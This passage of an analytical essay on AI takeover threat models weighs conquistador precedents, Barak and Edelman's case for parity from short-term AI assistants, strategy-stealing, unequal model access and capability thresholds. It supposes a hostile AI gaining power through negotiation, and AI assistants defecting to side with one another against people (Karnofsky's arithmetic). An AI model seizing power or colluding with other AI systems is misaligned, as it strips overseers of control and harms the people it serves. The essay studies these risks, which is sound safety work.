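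If the historians are right, the Spaniards tipped the balance in conflicts between much larger local forces. A small group can gain power this way, but their success is weak evidence that one could defeat a united opponent.

Matthew Barnett, a reader of Kokotajlo's post, argued that disease was the main cause. He cited an estimate that smallpox killed 60 to 90 per cent of the Incas within a few years, and said that such losses would shrink a state's army and wreck its ability to function. Kokotajlo replied that even a tenth of the Inca population vastly outnumbered the Spaniards, and that no plague helped Afonso. The timing in Mexico partly supports Kokotajlo, since Cortés had won his most important allies and taken the emperor hostage before smallpox arrived. In Peru, smallpox had probably killed an emperor and his heir, which led to the civil war, so the effects of disease and political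 division are hard to separate.

Chance also played a part. Portal, a University of Texas magazine, describes how the Inca ruler Atahualpa entered the town of Cajamarca with an unarmed bodyguard and walked into Pizarro's ambush. The Spaniards had spent the night expecting an attack, and one witness recalled men wetting themselves from terror. If Atahualpa had sent soldiers in first, Pizarro might be little known today.

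Kokotajlo thinks that three such conquests, by men from one small region within about thirty years, are too many to put down to luck. But he chose them because they succeeded. If a dozen expeditions to the Americas had each had a one in five chance, at least two would have succeeded nearly three-quarters of the time. (He says that the other parties mostly found no empire to conquer, so their failures reveal little about how well they would have fought one.)

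Kokotajlo's own explanation also gives less support to substitution than it seems to. He asks what would have happened if Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, and doubts that they would have taken over Mexico. If he is right, better weapons could not replace experience of conquest and diplomacy. The conquistadors made up for their small numbers with allies, but only because they were good at winning them. The cases are therefore more worrying as precedents for a machine that negotiates well than for one that is brilliant only at hacking or weapons design. Kokotajlo suggests that a machine skilled at negotiation might advise one human faction against another and end up as that faction's real ruler.

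### People with machines of their own

Barak and Edelman argue that a hostile AI with long-term goals would have to beat people helped by "short-term" AI systems, which do one checkable task at a time, such as writing secure code. They object that stories of AI takeover usually match a future machine against people as they are today.

The outcome of a contest between long-term and short-term AI systems depends on the difference in skill between the two sides. As with Elo ratings, adding the same amount to both sides leaves the expected result unchanged. Barak and Edelman conclude that takeover requires long-term systems to be far more useful than short-term ones in several key domains. They doubt that long-term systems will have this advantage because they expect long-term planning to have low returns.

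In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of people and chess programs consistently beat programs playing alone. Since AlphaZero, nobody seems to have held a major tournament for such teams, presumably because the human partners had nothing left to add. But someone who copies a program's moves still plays as well as the program, so to keep up, people need a program as good as their opponent's and the willingness to follow its advice.

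In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposes that for any strategy a hostile AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous one. Wei Dai objects in the comments that people may not understand a complex or subtle strategy well enough to copy it.

Barak and Edelman's partial answer is that checking an idea is easier than discovering it. Quantum mechanics took thousands of years to discover, but undergraduates now learn it. This works for ideas that have a manageable explanation. In their example of an AI chief executive, however, the strategy had no short explanation, and they thought a sensible board was unlikely to follow it blindly. A hostile AI wouldn't need a board's approval. If such strategies work, human caution would be a handicap, so the argument for parity still depends on Barak and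 Edelman's claim that the world is too unpredictable for them to work.

### When the sides are not level

Unequal access is the simplest way for parity to fail. A British institute estimates that freely available models trail the leading ones by four to seven months in hacking. In February 2026 it calculated that the length of task models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, the leading models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the freely available ones can. That difference could be decisive if the defences can stop the freely available models but not the leading ones.

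Slow adoption can lead to defeat even when everyone can buy the best system. The Incas eventually learned to fight the Spaniards. In a later rebellion, their ruler Manco Inca wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he couldn't retake the capital. Likewise, a hospital may have excellent software but take a month to install repairs, and so lose to an attacker who needs a day.

Equal skill also doesn't make two sides evenly matched if attack is easier than defence, as it can be in hacking, where one missed flaw may be enough. But ruling a country takes more than breaking into a water company, because attackers who want lasting power have to defend what they take. Attackers who only want to destroy don't face this constraint, which is why engineered diseases worry both Karnofsky and Barnett.

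Finally, the assistants may share a fault. Karnofsky argues that a balance of power between companies or governments won't help if their AI systems side with one another against people. Suppose people have a strength of 1, their assistants 9 and a hostile system 3. With loyal assistants, people lead 10 to 3. If a third of the assistants change sides, people lead only 7 to 6, and if all of them do, people trail 12 to 1. The assistants' loyalty can therefore matter more than the original attacker's strength.

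Barak and Edelman expect short-term assistants to have no such ambitions because, they argue, a system trained to do well on each task separately has no reason to sacrifice one task for later ones. Their argument is less reassuring now that companies also train AI agents on long tasks. Even loyal assistants could fail together, because a trick that fools one copy may fool every copy.

### What a capability threshold can miss

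Because Carlsmith's definition of advanced capability requires skill at only "some set of tasks", a system that was superb at hacking but poor at everything else could satisfy it. Whether such a system could gain decisive power would depend on whether money and access could get it everything else its plans required. Carlsmith's argument needs further premises, beyond advanced capability, to establish that such systems would seek power and succeed in disempowering people.

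The same wording could also miss a dangerous case. If each of Karnofsky's 300 million copies were only as good as an ordinary professional, none would outperform the best humans at anything, and they would meet the threshold only if someone tested them as a group.

Comparing machines with the best humans also doesn't specify what tools those humans have. A program that beats every unaided hacker has a large advantage if only its owner can use it, and perhaps none if every bank has a copy. Bostrom's definition of a superpower avoids this problem because it compares a system with the rest of civilisation, including everyone else's machines. But a system that met his definition would already be more capable than all its opponents combined, so the definition is of little use as an early warning.

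A threshold meant to trigger precautions can be much simpler than one meant to measure power, which would have to specify the defenders' tools, how many copies of the model someone could afford to run, and which other steps had to succeed. If a model can break into hospital computer systems, its developer has good reason to restrict access to it, whether or not it could ever take over a country.
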